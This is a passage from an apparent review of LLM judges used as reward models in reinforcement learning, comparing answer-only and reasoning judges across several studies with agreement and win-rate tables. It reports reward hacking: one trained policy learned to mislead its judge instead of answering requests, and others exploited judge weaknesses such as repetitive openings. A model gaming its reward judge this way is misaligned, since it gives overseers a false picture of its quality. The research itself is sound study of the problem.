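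Ratings also vary a lot over short periods. In one run with an untrained judge, the policy's gold rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, a rise about as large as the average lead in the table. Taking each run's highest rating therefore favours runs that fluctuate more. Averaging each run's best five ratings reduces this problem, and the answer-only judges still have seven wins and an average lead of 107 points.

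The choice of gold judge is a more serious concern. The gold judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by imitation, so it and the answer-only judges may share preferences that have nothing to do with good writing. Raychev and colleagues checked this in two of the settings with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which preferred the answer-only judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

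With 4-billion-parameter judges, the gold judge's ratings imply that the answer-only policy should win about 69% of the time, but the second judge preferred it in 17 of 40 comparisons. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the ratings imply about 82%, and the second judge preferred it in 25 of 40. Both shortfalls are larger than chance would easily explain. In the 4-billion-parameter setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line. The gold judge cannot penalise this repetition because it compares stories one pair at a time.

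### The opposite result with another gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on general requests and found that policies trained with reasoning judges were rated higher. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before scoring. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO. To avoid ties, they used the judge's probability-weighted average score as the reward.

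Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Did the gold judge rate the final policies highly? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | No |
| Answer-only, 14B, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation of the gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Yes |

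As usual, the policies trained with answer-only judges approached the maximum score from their own judge while their gold score fell. A larger judge delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Agreement on fixed data again didn't predict the outcome, since the one successful judge in the table agreed with the gold judge less often than either answer-only judge did.

The high gold scores did not mean that the responses were good. The researchers read the outputs of the most successful policy and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of answering the request. The same policy won about 90% of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where a different model was the judge. Judges that work in text, including gold judges, can be swayed by superficial content.

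The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained this way also failed in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, the judges that did best were those that worked most like the gold judge, which were answer-only judges when the gold judge was answer-only and judges that had imitated its reasoning when it reasoned. A policy that exploits its own judge's weaknesses may do well with a gold judge that shares them. Neither study can rule this out, because neither had people rate the final policies.

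### The storytelling judge as a training signal

Li and colleagues did use human raters. They trained a 72-billion-parameter story-writing model by GRPO, using their generative storytelling judge as the reward model. For each prompt, the system picks one of the policy's stories at random as a reference. Every other story gets a reward of +1 if the judge ranks it above the reference and −1 otherwise.

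This is a very coarse reward. With eight stories and a consistent judge, the reference is the best or worst a quarter of the time, and the other seven then all get the same reward. The reward still worked well. Annotators compared the resulting stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Lose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same policy before reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 10.1 | 17.5 |
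| A policy trained with a scalar reward model | 66.8 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |

The training method also gives extra weight to confident mistakes and uncertain successes. The scalar version in the table lacked this weighting, but when Li and colleagues added it, the policy trained with the generative judge still won 62.7% of comparisons.

That is good evidence that the better judge trained a better policy, but weak evidence about how the two families compare, because the scalar model was little better than guessing. A scalar model as accurate as LitBench's might have trained a much stronger policy.

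### What developers use

Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe scalar models as the typical choice for reinforcement learning in practice and generative models as a more recent alternative. Liu, Yu and colleagues point to the use of reasoning judges in training for safety and for reasoning problems whose answers a simple program can't check. These are researchers' descriptions of the field, which are weaker evidence than developers' accounts of their own training runs.

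One likely reason for the preference for scalar models is that they need less compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 processors to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge, and a full run took about 120 hours. Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, because the judge had to compare every response with all the others in its group.
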